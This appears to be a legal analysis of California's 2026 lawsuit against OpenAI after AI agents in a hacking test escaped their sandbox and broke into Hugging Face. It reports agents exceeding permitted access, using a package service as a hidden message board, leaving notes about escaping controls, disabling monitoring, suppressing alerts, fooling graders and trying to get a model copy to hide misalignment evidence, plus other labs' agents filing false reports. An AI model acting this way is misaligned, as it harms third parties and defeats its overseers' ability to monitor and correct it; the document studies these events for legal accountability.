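Bonta has a much better case on avoidability. OpenAI could point out that Hugging Face could have protected the credentials an agent used, which were exposed on the internet. But Hugging Face's customers could not control those credentials or know that OpenAI was running a test. The complaint's argument about cost slightly complicates the state's case, because OpenAI might say that outsiders who can pay to protect themselves can avoid the injury. The state would answer that nobody can reasonably be expected to buy protection against a stranger's secret experiment, and most judges would probably agree.

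The choice of test matters less for the Hugging Face attack than for minor incidents. If an agent entered a database without permission, read a few pages and left, the state would probably lose under the federal test, because nobody suffered a substantial injury. It could win under the policy approach, because a law against unauthorised access can apply even if the intruder damages nothing. The result under the balancing test would be uncertain, because the harm was slight but there was little reason to leave the agent unwatched. If most of the more than 80 incidents were of this kind, the federal test would limit the unfairness claim to a few serious ones.

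### What OpenAI knew before July

The state can show that a practice was unfair without proving that OpenAI knew it was dangerous, but Bonta has made that knowledge central to his case. Holtzclaw reports him saying that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures". Under the balancing test, a judge is likely to be harsher on a company that recognised a danger and carried on.

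The best evidence is that a team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled the package service's failure in July may not have known about the message board, as OpenAI says, but the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. If the team did not pass the warning on, that also looks like the poor oversight the state alleges.

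The complaint leaves open whether OpenAI "ignored" the signs or "missed" them, and the difference matters. Managers chose to take the risk if they understood what the board meant and resumed testing anyway, but they were careless if the information never reached them. The available evidence fits carelessness better, at least for the leaders who dealt with the July outage.

In August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI that they wanted it to preserve notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). These notes show what the agent was doing, but they would prove OpenAI's knowledge only if a person read them, or a monitoring system flagged them, before the attack.

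The alleged uploads to RubyGems and edits to DseWiki may not have been further warnings to OpenAI, even though EconoTimes dates them to May and June. The complaint says that OpenAI and others have identified attacks on code databases and informational websites since the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI learned about RubyGems and DseWiki only then, those events could not have warned it. They would still support the claim of inadequate monitoring, because a company monitoring its agents properly should have noticed thousands of uploads.

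### Disclosures after the breach

Bonta also relies on OpenAI's October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring and its November research on how supervision is becoming harder. The complaint, as quoted by Boone, accuses the company of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".

The evidence rule on later precautions probably would not exclude these disclosures, because they report findings rather than precautions. But research published in November cannot by itself show what OpenAI understood in July. The agents that disabled monitoring may have been more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, and a different system may have monitored them.

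The dates of the underlying work could be more revealing. If some of the November experiments took place in the spring, or if agents had interfered with monitoring before July, then OpenAI ran the test knowing that its monitoring was unreliable. The state could request the relevant records in discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over evidence. For any test since October, OpenAI can hardly say it was unaware of the problem.

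OpenAI can present the November finding as evidence that supervising advanced models is an unsolved scientific problem, which no company could have been expected to solve by July. The state can reply that developers who cannot rely on supervising their models should put more effort into isolating them. This reply is persuasive because isolation does not require understanding what a model intends.

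A similar argument is likely over OpenAI's August statement that its models are "now powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. The word "now" suggests that the danger was new. But OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure this kind of ability, so it must at least have considered the possibility.

According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also mentions that on 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, which ended on 1 October. The pause shows that the company could stop work when it thought the risk was serious enough. After the package service failed in July, however, agents were back on the internet within four days. The comparison is better evidence of what OpenAI could have done in July than of what it knew then, because by September it had a major breach to learn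 from.

### Is internal research a business practice?

If OpenAI argues that a laboratory experiment falls outside the UCL, its strongest supporting fact is that most of the July activity came from a research model it never meant to release. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says the company "released" an experimental model in July, but this does not match OpenAI's account, and California should not rely on it.

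Bonta does not need to show that OpenAI released the model. A carmaker that tests a prototype on a public road is conducting its business, even if it later scraps the design, and the same reasoning applies to testing an AI model. The statute covers a business "act" as well as a "practice", so the state would not have to show that OpenAI tested this way routinely.

The argument may work a little better for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit defendant, which could say that it sells nothing and did not run the test. The first point is weak if the foundation controls a business that sells products, but to answer the second, the state would have to show what the foundation itself did or approved. Neither point would help OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit defendant. On the whole, this is the weakest of OpenAI's likely defences.

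### Does it matter that other developers had the same problem?

Some evidence supports OpenAI's public reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Meta said on 6 August that one of its models had got onto the internet and hacked another company, according to the Associated Press story *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (SHOOTonline, 2026). Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during cybersecurity testing by Irregular, a firm it had hired. The nonprofits suing five developers cite press reports that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another bypassed a paywall to obtain Georgia's vote count data.

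These cases show that models from several companies can act beyond their instructions. They are weaker evidence on whether OpenAI contained its agents properly. Meta described a configuration error by a contractor, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in a channel that the company had deliberately left open, after weeks of warning signs. The two Anthropic examples, as the nonprofits describe them, involve no mass escape from a test.

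Common practice can be evidence of what is reasonable, but courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. The AI industry's practice does not seem very reassuring. Johnson notes that groups such as METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. OpenAI did not meet even that standard in July because, by its own account, its automated monitoring did not cover the test. This is a strong answer to a defence based on industry practice.

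The state can also use OpenAI's defence against it. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI allege that the five companies know there is "no reliable method" to control their systems. If OpenAI agrees, the argument that it neglected an obvious fix becomes weaker, but its decision to test powerful attacking agents near an open channel becomes harder to defend.

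The timing limits how either side can use the other incidents. Meta disclosed its incident after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could not have learned from that announcement in time to prevent the attack. The timing of the disclosure would matter less if the companies had privately told one another about earlier incidents.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is mostly political. Prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to sue, and a defendant usually cannot escape liability by showing that others did the same thing. The argument could still influence a judge deciding how strict an order should be, since new restrictions on OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to test as before.

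### Testing as a safety measure

The strongest defence is that dangerous-capability tests protect the public. A developer that never lets a model attempt an attack may not discover what the model can do until customers have it. The safeguards in public products would interfere with these tests, because a developer learns little about whether a model could attack a program if the model refuses to try. On this view, the state is trying to penalise OpenAI for the kind of research that a responsible company ought to do.

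If developers risk penalties when a test goes wrong but face no similar risk for skipping it, some will test less. A judge would have reason to consider this under the balancing test, and to count the testing as a benefit to consumers under the federal test.

But the defence justifies only some of what OpenAI did. Removing a model's refusals makes the measurement more accurate, but leaving a route to the internet or failing to monitor the agents does not obviously do so. Testing a model without refusals also calls for stronger containment, just as an experiment with a live virus calls for a more secure laboratory. The complaint accepts that AI can help guard against cyberattacks, but objects to testing without adequate safeguards and oversight.

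OpenAI's best response would be to show that the test needed the open channel. The agents used the package service to install software, and cutting it off might have stopped them from completing tasks that a real attacker could complete. OpenAI could presumably have copied the packages they were most likely to need onto the test machines beforehand, but this would have made the test somewhat less realistic. OpenAI has better information than the state about how much realism would have been lost, and if the loss would have been large, the balancing test becomes closer than Bonta suggests. Even then, OpenAI would have to explain why it did not watch the channel more carefully, particularly after agents had already used it to leave each other messages.

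## Unsafe agent testing as an unlawful practice

Under the unlawful prong, Bonta could win by showing that OpenAI's testing broke some other law, without asking a judge to weigh the testing's harms against its benefits. The UCL treats that violation as unfair competition in its own right, so one act can make a company liable under both laws. The other law can be federal, state or local, and civil or criminal, and the plaintiff does not need the right to sue under it. In the Lucky case, a private plaintiff brought a UCL claim over tobacco sales to minors based on section 308, a criminal statute that prosecutors enforce.

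The drawback is that the claim under the unlawful prong fails if OpenAI did not break the borrowed law, perhaps because that law required knowledge that nobody at the company had. The state would then have to rely on the other two prongs.

A case that Bonta and San Francisco's city attorney filed in February 2026 shows how the borrowing works. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the Gatalog Foundation, a Florida corporation, and others of distributing computer code for 3D-printing guns. The first two claims each rest on a section of the Civil Code, one that restricts distributing such computer code and one that forbids helping with illegal gunmaking. The third claim, under the UCL, depends almost entirely on the same two breaches. The People seek $25,000 for each violation of the Civil Code sections and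 another $2,500 for each UCL violation.

### Which laws the state relies on

It is less clear which laws Bonta borrows against OpenAI. The caption cites only the UCL and Civil Code section 3494, which lets authorised public bodies abate a public nuisance. In the opening paragraph, Bonta accuses OpenAI of "violations of California law" but does not list them. Neither Xinhua nor Boone identifies a borrowed law in their reports on the complaint.

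Besides the UCL, public nuisance is the only law that Bonta is known to have pleaded, and he may or may not also use it to support the UCL claim. That claim could also rest on SB 53, the state's computer-crime statute or OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Bonta. The caption of the Gatalog complaint lists the two gun-code sections because the People also sued under them directly. The OpenAI caption does not list SB 53, which suggests that Bonta made no direct claim under it, but he could still have used it as a basis for the UCL claim.

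### Public nuisance

Civil Code section 3479 defines a nuisance to include anything that harms health, offends the senses, or obstructs the use of property in a way that disturbs people's enjoyment of property or daily life. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if some suffer more than others.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), the standard jury instruction, lists what a plaintiff must prove under these definitions. An ordinary person would have to find the condition disturbing, the harm must outweigh the social usefulness of the defendant's conduct, and the conduct must be a substantial factor in causing the harm. Private plaintiffs, but not public prosecutors, must also show that they suffered a different type of harm from the general public. The interference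 must be substantial, meaning that it causes significant harm, and unreasonable. Deciding whether it is unreasonable involves much the same weighing as the balancing test for unfairness, so a judge who found the testing unfair under that test would probably find it unreasonable here.

OpenAI's most promising objection is that no public right is at stake. A break-in at Hugging Face mainly violates the company's private rights, and many private break-ins do not obviously add up to a violation of a right that the public holds in common, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. According to Boone, Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's actions could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. That sounds more like a violation of a public right, but it depends on possible future harm, since the known damage in July was much smaller.

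The state's best example of interference with something the public shares may be the suspension of new registrations at RubyGems in May. If the state can prove that OpenAI's agents caused the suspension, it will have shown a concrete obstruction that affected many people at once. The more than 80 incidents are less useful here because they presumably affected different people at different times.

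### What the companies knew in ConAgra

The most useful precedent for Bonta is a lawsuit that ten California cities and counties brought against three companies that had made or sold lead paint. A trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to deal with the hazard in people's homes. In *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company et al* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld most of the decision. According to Justia's summary, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017), the paint could be a public nuisance even though no statute or regulation had declared it unlawful. By the same reasoning, Bonta does not need a statute on sandboxes to argue that unsafe agent testing is a public nuisance.

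The case also helps him argue that a public right is at stake. The paint was inside private homes, but the court accepted that the community had a collective interest in the safety of the children living there. A judge could find a similar interest in the security of the computers that businesses, hospitals and governments depend on, although a child's health is a more compelling interest than a company's data.

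ConAgra is less helpful on knowledge. The court required proof that the companies actually knew of the hazard when they promoted lead paint for indoor use. The state could use circumstantial evidence, but only if it showed that a company "must have known", not just that it "should have known". The judges inferred actual knowledge from what was commonly known in the industry. A lawyer for the paint manufacturers had attended a 1910 congressional hearing at which witnesses described the danger of lead dust, and a trade association official had given a speech about that danger in 1914. In the 1930s another association told its members that children were often being poisoned.

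Under this standard, showing that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" would not be enough, because a company can fail to foresee something foreseeable. Bonta's separate allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous matters more. To support it, he can cite the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and the team that saw agents on the internet in May. His allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs is only partly useful, since missing them would suggest only that OpenAI should have known of the danger.

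The state would not have to prove that OpenAI knew how an attack would happen. Sherwin-Williams, one of the paint companies, argued that it could not have known of the risk from very small amounts of lead in household dust. The court replied that the company only had to know that the paint posed a serious risk to children, not exactly how the lead would reach them. OpenAI could argue that it did not know about the software flaws its agents used, but this may not defeat the claim if it knew that agents skilled at hacking were likely to escape.

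The ConAgra standard also may not apply to OpenAI. The paint companies sold a lawful product that other people applied, so the court looked for something worse than selling a defective product or failing to warn about it. It found that the companies had deliberately promoted paint for a use they knew to be hazardous. OpenAI, by contrast, ran its agents itself. The Judicial Council cites other decisions under which a nuisance can result from negligence, or from failing to act when there is a duty to act. Bonta could argue that these decisions fit a company that directly controls a dangerous activity. OpenAI would probably reply that ConAgra requires the defendant to have created the nuisance "knowingly".

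If the state relies on negligence, however, it must prove all the elements of negligence. The Judicial Council quotes a decision that a nuisance claim succeeds or fails with a negligence claim when both are based on the same lack of care. Bonta would then have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to strangers on the internet.

### Causation

Causation should be easier to prove against OpenAI than it was against the paint companies. A substantial factor need only be more than negligible or theoretical, and even "a very minor force" can qualify. The companies had advertised lead paint decades before the trial. They blamed the current hazard on painters, architects and neglectful owners, but the court held that the trial judge could reasonably connect the hazard to the advertising. In the Hugging Face attack, no person intervened between the actions of OpenAI's agents and the damage. Flaws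 in third-party software and exposed credentials contributed to the breach, but OpenAI would still be a substantial factor.

The companies did win on homes built after 1950. The cities and counties had no evidence of any promotion of lead paint for indoor use after that year, and the court refused to assume that earlier advertising had kept influencing buyers for the next 30 years. It sent the case back to the trial judge to recalculate the fund.

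OpenAI could use that part of the ruling to argue that past failures do not prove a present danger. To connect the July failures to a continuing nuisance, the state would need evidence that the safeguards OpenAI has since added were inadequate or that the company was still testing unsafely. The October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring helps the state's case on this point. The state would also need to link each earlier incident to OpenAI, particularly the disruption at RubyGems.

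### Is the risk of future attacks enough?

Bonta's nuisance claim relies heavily on harm that has not happened yet. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's testing poses a continuing threat "to any computer or network connected to the internet", and that the company is developing models far more advanced than those on the market. The office also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

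California decisions differ on whether a threat of harm is enough to establish a nuisance. In 1978 an appeals court called damage or injury an essential element. But in 1946 an appeals court had said that fear of injury from a dangerous condition could alone be a nuisance if it interfered with people's comfortable enjoyment of their property. Two years later another court accepted that a fire hazard could be a public nuisance, at least when combined with other conditions. ConAgra also supports preventive action. The court upheld an order to repair water leaks in homes where the lead paint was still intact, because leaks could make the paint deteriorate and poison children later.

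These decisions involved existing physical hazards. A judge could inspect a fire trap or test a wall for lead, but OpenAI has rebuilt its testing environment since July, and a future model's behaviour is much harder to predict. The state would do better to describe the nuisance as a continuing practice of testing dangerous agents without adequate containment. It could use the July attack to prove that the practice causes harm, and the later disclosures as evidence that the danger persists. The employees' warning is weaker evidence because it concerns a catastrophic loss of control, which would be very different from what happened to Hugging Face.

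A real attack followed by evidence of continuing weaknesses is probably enough to get the claim to trial. A nuisance claim based only on what a more powerful model might do would be much weaker.

### Can the nuisance support the UCL claim?

If the testing was a public nuisance, the state can argue that it was also an unlawful business practice. A claim under the UCL's unlawful prong can rest on a violation of the Civil Code, and California also treats maintaining a public nuisance as a crime. A nuisance claim can lead to an order to end the hazard, and the UCL claim would let the state seek civil penalties as well.

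OpenAI could object that section 3479 defines a nuisance without specifying what conduct a company must avoid. A judge would have to decide whether the harm was unreasonable before calling the practice unlawful, so the unlawful prong would repeat the argument about unfairness. The objection has some force, but the definition is still law, and proving a nuisance takes more than a judge's view that a business acted unfairly.

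If the People cannot prove a public right or a sufficient harm, the nuisance claim fails, and so does the part of the UCL claim that borrows it. The same judge would probably decide both claims. The Court of Appeal rejected the paint companies' argument that they had been wrongly denied a jury.

### SB 53

SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, took effect on 1 January 2026 and seems at first to fit the case better than a nuisance law with roots in the sixteenth century. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or their compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for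 each violation, depending on its severity.

SB 53's reporting duty probably did not cover the breach. In the week of OpenAI's first disclosure, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that developers have 15 days to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident. But the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The known damage at Hugging Face was far below these thresholds.

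The exclusion may be narrower than KQED's summary suggests. It applies to a further category of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the company could not rely on the exclusion simply because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. The state would still have to prove both the deception and the increased risk, and the agents' attempts to fool a grader might not count as deceiving their developer about its controls.

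KQED also wrote before much of the evidence was public. OpenAI later reported that agents deployed inside the company had suppressed alerts. Because those agents were deployed, the exclusion for evaluations might not apply to them. Whether OpenAI had to report that episode, and did so in time, could matter more under SB 53 than the attack on Hugging Face.

The duty to follow a published framework is a better basis for the unlawful prong. SB 53 holds a developer liable for violating the framework it publishes under the statute, which could make the monitoring commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework legally binding. The statute also requires the published framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of the developer's models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

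This theory would work only if the framework OpenAI published under SB 53 included the monitoring commitments and those commitments applied to internal tests. If so, the company's admission that its automated monitoring did not extend to ExploitGym would be very damaging. This is probably the most direct way to treat the lack of monitoring as unlawful, though Bonta is not known to have pleaded it.

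### Why lead with the older law?

A single violation of SB 53 could cost OpenAI $1 million, as much as 400 violations of the UCL at $2,500 each. There are still good reasons to lead with the UCL, the older law.

SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, whereas much of Bonta's evidence concerns smaller incidents. The law's false-statement rule is similarly limited, and it cannot apply to statements OpenAI made before 2026. The UCL covers misleading statements about ordinary security as well as catastrophes, and its unfair prong lets the state challenge carelessness without identifying a rule that OpenAI broke. It also allows injunctions and restitution, while the $1 million under SB 53 is only a penalty.

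Bonta's lack of information is another likely reason. To prove that OpenAI should have reported a particular incident, he would need to know what the agents did, what harm followed and when the company found out. He says OpenAI gave him only selected and redacted descriptions. A broad UCL claim lets him start the case with what he has and seek the missing records in discovery.

Bonta may be able to sue under the UCL and still seek the larger penalty. The Gatalog complaint seeks both kinds of penalty for much the same conduct, and Bonta could ask to add a direct SB 53 claim if OpenAI's records supported one. But SB 53 was less than a year old when he sued, and hardly any court decisions explain terms such as "catastrophic risk". If he lost on one of those terms, SB 53 could become harder to use against every other developer.

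### California's computer-crime statute

Penal Code section 502 makes it a crime to knowingly enter someone else's computer without permission, or to knowingly do things such as copy data or disrupt services once they have access. If OpenAI's employees had done what its agents did at Hugging Face, the state could base its unlawful-practice claim on a straightforward violation of section 502.

Showing that OpenAI acted "knowingly" is difficult. KQED said that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said it would probably be a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when KQED asked him to imagine a foreign state doing the same thing intentionally. The comparison conveys how serious the intrusion was, but it assumes the intention that is missing from OpenAI's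 case.

Bonta could argue that OpenAI "caused" the access, since section 502 also applies to someone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer to be accessed. This would answer the objection that no employee accessed Hugging Face's servers, but he would still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. A person who releases a self-spreading virus knows that it will enter other people's computers, even without choosing which ones. OpenAI, however, put its agents in a sandbox that it says was meant to keep them out of other people's computers.

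Arguing that the agents themselves knew what they were doing would not help much either. Some of their written reasoning might show they understood they were in another company's system, but the law attributes employees' knowledge to a company because employees are people acting on its behalf. Extending this rule to software would be a major step, and a judge could easily avoid it in a case that also includes claims based on carelessness. Bonta has said he does not want to let OpenAI blame its machines, so he would presumably prefer to focus on what its managers did.

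The team that noticed forbidden internet access in May gives the state some evidence of knowledge, but knowing about internet access does not prove knowing about a break-in. The state would have a much stronger case if records showed that staff saw agents entering an outside system and let the test continue. With more than 80 incidents, such records may exist, but the public evidence about Hugging Face does not show that staff did this.

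Section 502 also lets a computer's owner sue for compensation, which the UCL does not. Hugging Face could sue under section 502, but it would face the same problem of proving knowledge. For Bonta, section 502 is probably more useful as a statement of public policy under the UCL's unfair prong than as a law borrowed under its unlawful prong.

### The October 2025 agreement

Bonta had obtained safety commitments from OpenAI a year before he sued. After investigating the company's restructuring plans for about a year and a half, he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI had agreed to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and remain in California.

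The agreement is unlikely to qualify as a borrowed law. It binds OpenAI only because the company accepted it, and California courts do not normally treat a breach of contract by itself as an unlawful practice under the UCL. Bonta could try to enforce the agreement directly, or look for a duty in charity law, since he supervises charities as attorney general. The complaint's caption mentions neither the agreement nor charity law.

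It would also be hard to prove that OpenAI broke a general promise to prioritise safety. A company can prioritise safety and still make mistakes, and OpenAI would argue that testing for dangerous capabilities was part of keeping the promise. A specific commitment to isolate or monitor agents would help California's case much more. The foundation kept a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release, but most of the July activity came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

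The agreement could still help with the nuisance claim. If the state argues that OpenAI had a duty to protect the public and failed to act, the company's promise to the attorney general is evidence that it accepted some responsibility for protecting the public. The agreement also makes it harder for the OpenAI Foundation to argue that only the for-profit company was responsible for testing, particularly if the foundation's safety committee reviewed the plans for ExploitGym or received reports about the agents' message board.

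## Safety statements as a deceptive practice

Under the fraudulent prong, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public statements about its tests did not match how it ran them. At the press conference, he said the company had "misled consumers and the public", Barmann reports. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", but broke its own internal policies and continued the tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

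With this claim, the state can avoid much of the argument over how secure a sandbox ought to be, but it has to identify a false or misleading statement. The safety statements OpenAI is known to have made before July are mostly narrower than the assurances Bonta describes.

### What OpenAI told the public

In the complaint's introduction, Bonta paraphrases OpenAI's assurances instead of quoting them. He says the company claimed to monitor its models robustly and to test them in sandboxes secure enough to keep them from breaking out. The exact wording matters because saying that no model can break out is close to a guarantee, and saying only that the company uses sandboxes is a much weaker commitment.

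In a later passage, which Boone quotes, Bonta calls the promises deceptive because OpenAI "in truth" developed models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and hide their misbehaviour. OpenAI had told outsiders about some of that behaviour before the breach, which weakens this contrast. METR's (2026) report of 26 June on GPT-5.6 Sol described incidents that OpenAI had shared, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

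Some of OpenAI's statements from before July commit the company to much more than others. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from that state's June suit over ChatGPT, quotes a page on which OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission". The Preparedness Framework is more specific. Fortune (2026) reported in February that it requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of deploying a model without these safeguards. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

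OpenAI also published figures on how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the company said the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did on a task. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. OpenAI added that the monitor had caught every case employees reported separately.

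Finally, OpenAI made safety statements in its system cards, where it reports its safety work on new models. In the card for the late-June preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability as High and wrote that it had put safeguards in place to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

| Date | What OpenAI stated | What emerged later | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
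| On its website on 1 June 2026 | Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI did not extend its product safeguards to all internal tests | Opinion or aspiration |
| In force by February 2026 | Models with high cybersecurity risk need special safeguards against misalignment | Monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not run on the July tests | Promise |
| Before the July breach | A monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories | The monitoring covered most internal coding work but not the July tests | Checkable fact |
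| Late June 2026 | GPT-5.6 has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" its risks | Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the July attack while OpenAI was testing it with reduced safeguards | Fact (the safeguards exist) and opinion (they are enough) |

None of these statements amounts to a claim that OpenAI watched its hacking tests constantly. The closest match to Bonta's paraphrase is a heading in the technical report that OpenAI published in August, after the breach: "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". The heading is unlikely to have deceived anyone who read on, because the following pages describe how agents broke out of that environment. But it suggests that people at OpenAI routinely described these tests as secure, and the state will want to find out whether they told customers the same thing before July.

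According to the same report, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, the date of METR's report. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to agents using the service as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. This is further evidence of what OpenAI knew, and it also affects the deception claim. An assurance about secure testing that was fair in April would have been much harder to defend by the end of June, even if OpenAI had only left it on its website.

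### Who is likely to be deceived?

Under California appellate decisions, the state must show that a significant portion of the public, or of a statement's intended audience, would probably be misled when reading it reasonably. A theoretical risk of confusion is not enough, but the state does not have to identify a customer who relied on any of these statements.

The intended readers therefore matter. A security engineer who reads that GPT-5.6 has safeguards will probably understand that OpenAI is describing the version it sells, and may know that developers switch some protections off to measure a model's abilities. A casual user of ChatGPT may take the same sentence to cover everything OpenAI does with the model. OpenAI will want the judge to read its statements as the engineer would, at least in system cards, which few casual users read.

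OpenAI can also argue that nobody could have thought its work was free of danger, because its own leaders repeatedly warned about it. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI against five AI developers collects many such warnings, including a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is a poor defence to a claim about precautions, because a general warning about danger doesn't tell people that a particular precaution is missing, and it gives them more reason to care what the company says about its precautions.

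The Preparedness Framework raises a different problem because it is mainly a set of commitments. A company that breaks a promise has not necessarily lied, since it may have meant to keep it. The state would do better to argue that a published policy also describes current practice, because readers of a safety framework will reasonably assume that the company follows it. The allegation that OpenAI failed to comply with its own policies would then directly support the deception claim, provided that the policies were public. If OpenAI broke only confidential rules, nobody outside the company knew of them or relied on them, but breaking them could still contradict a public claim that OpenAI tests carefully.

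The ambiguity that OpenAI admitted in February might not help it much, because the judge would decide what readers probably understood, regardless of what the drafters meant. After the Midas Project's accusation, OpenAI also knew that at least some people read the framework as a firm commitment. Good faith is a defence to SB 53's ban on false statements, but not to a claim under the fraudulent prong.

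A statement of opinion can also deceive if it implies facts that are untrue. When OpenAI wrote in its system card that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks of GPT-5.6, it implied that it had a reasonable basis for that opinion. The available evidence suggests that it did, at least for the public product. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This makes the system card statement one of the harder ones for the state to challenge.

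### True statements that mislead

A statement can violate the UCL even if it is entirely true. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a case about Nike's defence of its factories, the California Supreme Court confirmed that the law covers true advertising with a "capacity, likelihood or tendency to deceive or confuse the public".

OpenAI's monitoring figures are the best candidate for this theory. OpenAI wrote in August that before the breach it was monitoring many of its training runs and "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, so the figures may well be accurate. But someone who learns that the company checks tens of millions of routine coding sessions could easily assume that it also checks the fewer but far more dangerous sessions in which it asks models to attack software. OpenAI did not monitor those sessions.

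OpenAI would reply that it had described a monitor for coding agents and claimed nothing about other work. This is a good reply if OpenAI made the claim only about coding agents. It would be much less convincing if OpenAI had cited the same figures elsewhere, such as in a sales presentation, as evidence that it supervises its models in general.

The state would have a harder time basing a claim on silence alone. California courts generally hold a business liable for omitting a fact only if the fact contradicts something the business said or the business had a duty to disclose it. OpenAI had no obvious general duty to tell ChatGPT users how it ran its internal tests, so the state would do better to tie each omission to a particular statement that was misleading without the omitted fact.

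METR's report gives OpenAI some support. METR credited the company with "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" and with sharing the incidents this monitoring revealed. A company that wanted to hide misbehaviour would not normally give an outside evaluator the evidence and let it publish. But METR also warned that a fall in visible misbehaviour might mean only that models had learned to avoid detection, and that conventional pre-release tests could not rule this out.

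Much depends on whether OpenAI told METR before 26 June about the warning signs that an OpenAI team noticed in late May. If it did, its silence towards the wider public looks fairly innocent. If it did not, METR's praise was based on incomplete information, and the state could accuse OpenAI of profiting from an endorsement it knew to be uninformed. The praise may also never have covered tests such as ExploitGym, because "internal deployments" normally means models that staff use in their work.

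### Statements after the breach

Bonta could also challenge what OpenAI said after it learned of the attack, as he did in his case over the 23andMe breach. He alleges that 23andMe told customers there had been no security incident within its systems while it was negotiating a ransom with the attacker, who had told the company about weaknesses in those systems.

Nothing known about OpenAI's conduct is comparable. The company disclosed its part a day after linking its agents to the attack. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) clarified that the "pre-release model" in its first announcement was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. The original phrase could have led readers to expect a product launch, but OpenAI corrected it within a week and so did little to deceive anyone.

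The state has a stronger argument in the gap between the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed and the more than 80 it reported to the attorney general. In July, OpenAI said it had so far found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face breach. That could be true and still have given readers the impression that there was little else to find. Whether the statement was misleading depends on how many of the other incidents OpenAI had already identified by then, since a count that rises as an investigation continues is not deceptive in itself.

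### Vague boasts

Courts do not penalise puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would take it as a statement of fact. Florida's complaint, for example, quotes Altman promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which OpenAI could plausibly call puffery. It also quotes OpenAI's claim that a ChatGPT agent surpasses human performance on realistic data science tasks by a significant margin, which is a factual claim because someone could run the tasks and compare the scores.

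By this standard, the statement that safety is "core to our mission" is probably too general to support a penalty by itself. It expresses a priority, and no measurement could prove it false. The state could still use it as background to show that OpenAI wanted the public to associate the company with safety.

The system card for the wider release of GPT-5.6 comes closer to being actionable. In it, OpenAI called the launch safeguards "our most robust yet". That compares them only with OpenAI's earlier safeguards, so it could be true even if all of them were poor. A judge could in principle check the comparison, but the state has little reason to try, because the safeguards on the public product were not the ones that failed in July.

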